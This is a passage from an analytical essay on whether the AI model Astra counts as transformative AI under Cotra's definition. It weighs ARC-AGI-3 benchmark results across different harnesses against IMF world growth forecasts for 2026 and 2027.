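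The model also mattered a great deal. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an eighth of Astra's score in the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. Tripling 7.8% would still leave Sol well below Astra's score without those settings. TNW points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% involves different harnesses as well as different models, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

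The two scores don't show that Astra is a system of several models. The adapter contributes no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep using work it has already done, and training costs the same with or without it. But Cotra defines a transformative model by what would happen if many copies of it ran, and a copy always runs inside some software. The results suggest that predicting what the copies would do requires specifying that software. A model could also become transformative after its training ended, if somebody wrote a better harness for it.

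ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter score is probably more relevant to Cotra's forecast, because a company that wanted to change the economy wouldn't leave out software that made its model work better.

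In a third test, Astra could also write and run code. It built tools for each game, including a program to find its way through a maze and another to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In Cotra's example of a quicker route, people wrote the code that joined the models. When the model writes the code itself, the combination still comes from one training run.

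The benchmark is also relevant to Cotra's worked example of a $200 million model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI sells Astra mainly for other work, so at least a limited version of this skill now comes with a general model. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize also does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

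### World growth in October 2026

Cotra's definition uses an economic test rather than benchmarks, and by that test the world is nowhere near transformative AI. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. Ten times the 2026 rate would be 31%.

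The IMF doesn't expect anything close to this soon. In its scenario of high returns on AI investment, companies build more than in the main forecast, and productivity rises further and earlier. This makes world output 0.6% higher in 2029 than in the main forecast, according to 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese report on the same publication. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, while growing ten times as fast would require about 28.

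Much of AI's present effect on growth comes from building data centres and making chips, which count as output before any model does useful work. The IMF thinks it "remains to be seen" whether this demand will speed up productivity growth, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). Other events can easily hide small effects on growth. The war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and an IMF official estimated that world growth would have been 2.5% this year if countries and companies hadn't drawn down reserves, switched suppliers and cut demand. Those measures added as much in one year as the IMF's optimistic AI scenario adds by 2029.

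Transformative AI could come from one model or a system of several, and it arrives by whichever route is quicker. Growth of 3.1% therefore suggests that neither route has yet had its effect, but it doesn't indicate which is closer.

Low growth doesn't rule out that a transformative model already exists, because firms take time to adopt a technology. It would be stronger evidence against this if it continued for several years after a model became widely available, since Cotra expected her model to double output within a couple of years of arriving in the economy of 2020. Physical limits could lengthen the delay. According to TNW's summary of Anthropic's view, even AI that designed its own successors would still have to wait decades to find out what a drug does over decades of use.

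If growth did reach 30%, the statistics would show how much the world produced but not which models had done the work. Ten specialised models could raise output by as much as many copies of one general model. Telling these cases apart would require usage records, such as Ramp's bills or the model that each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents was running, and tests of how much of the work one model could still do if a company switched off the others.
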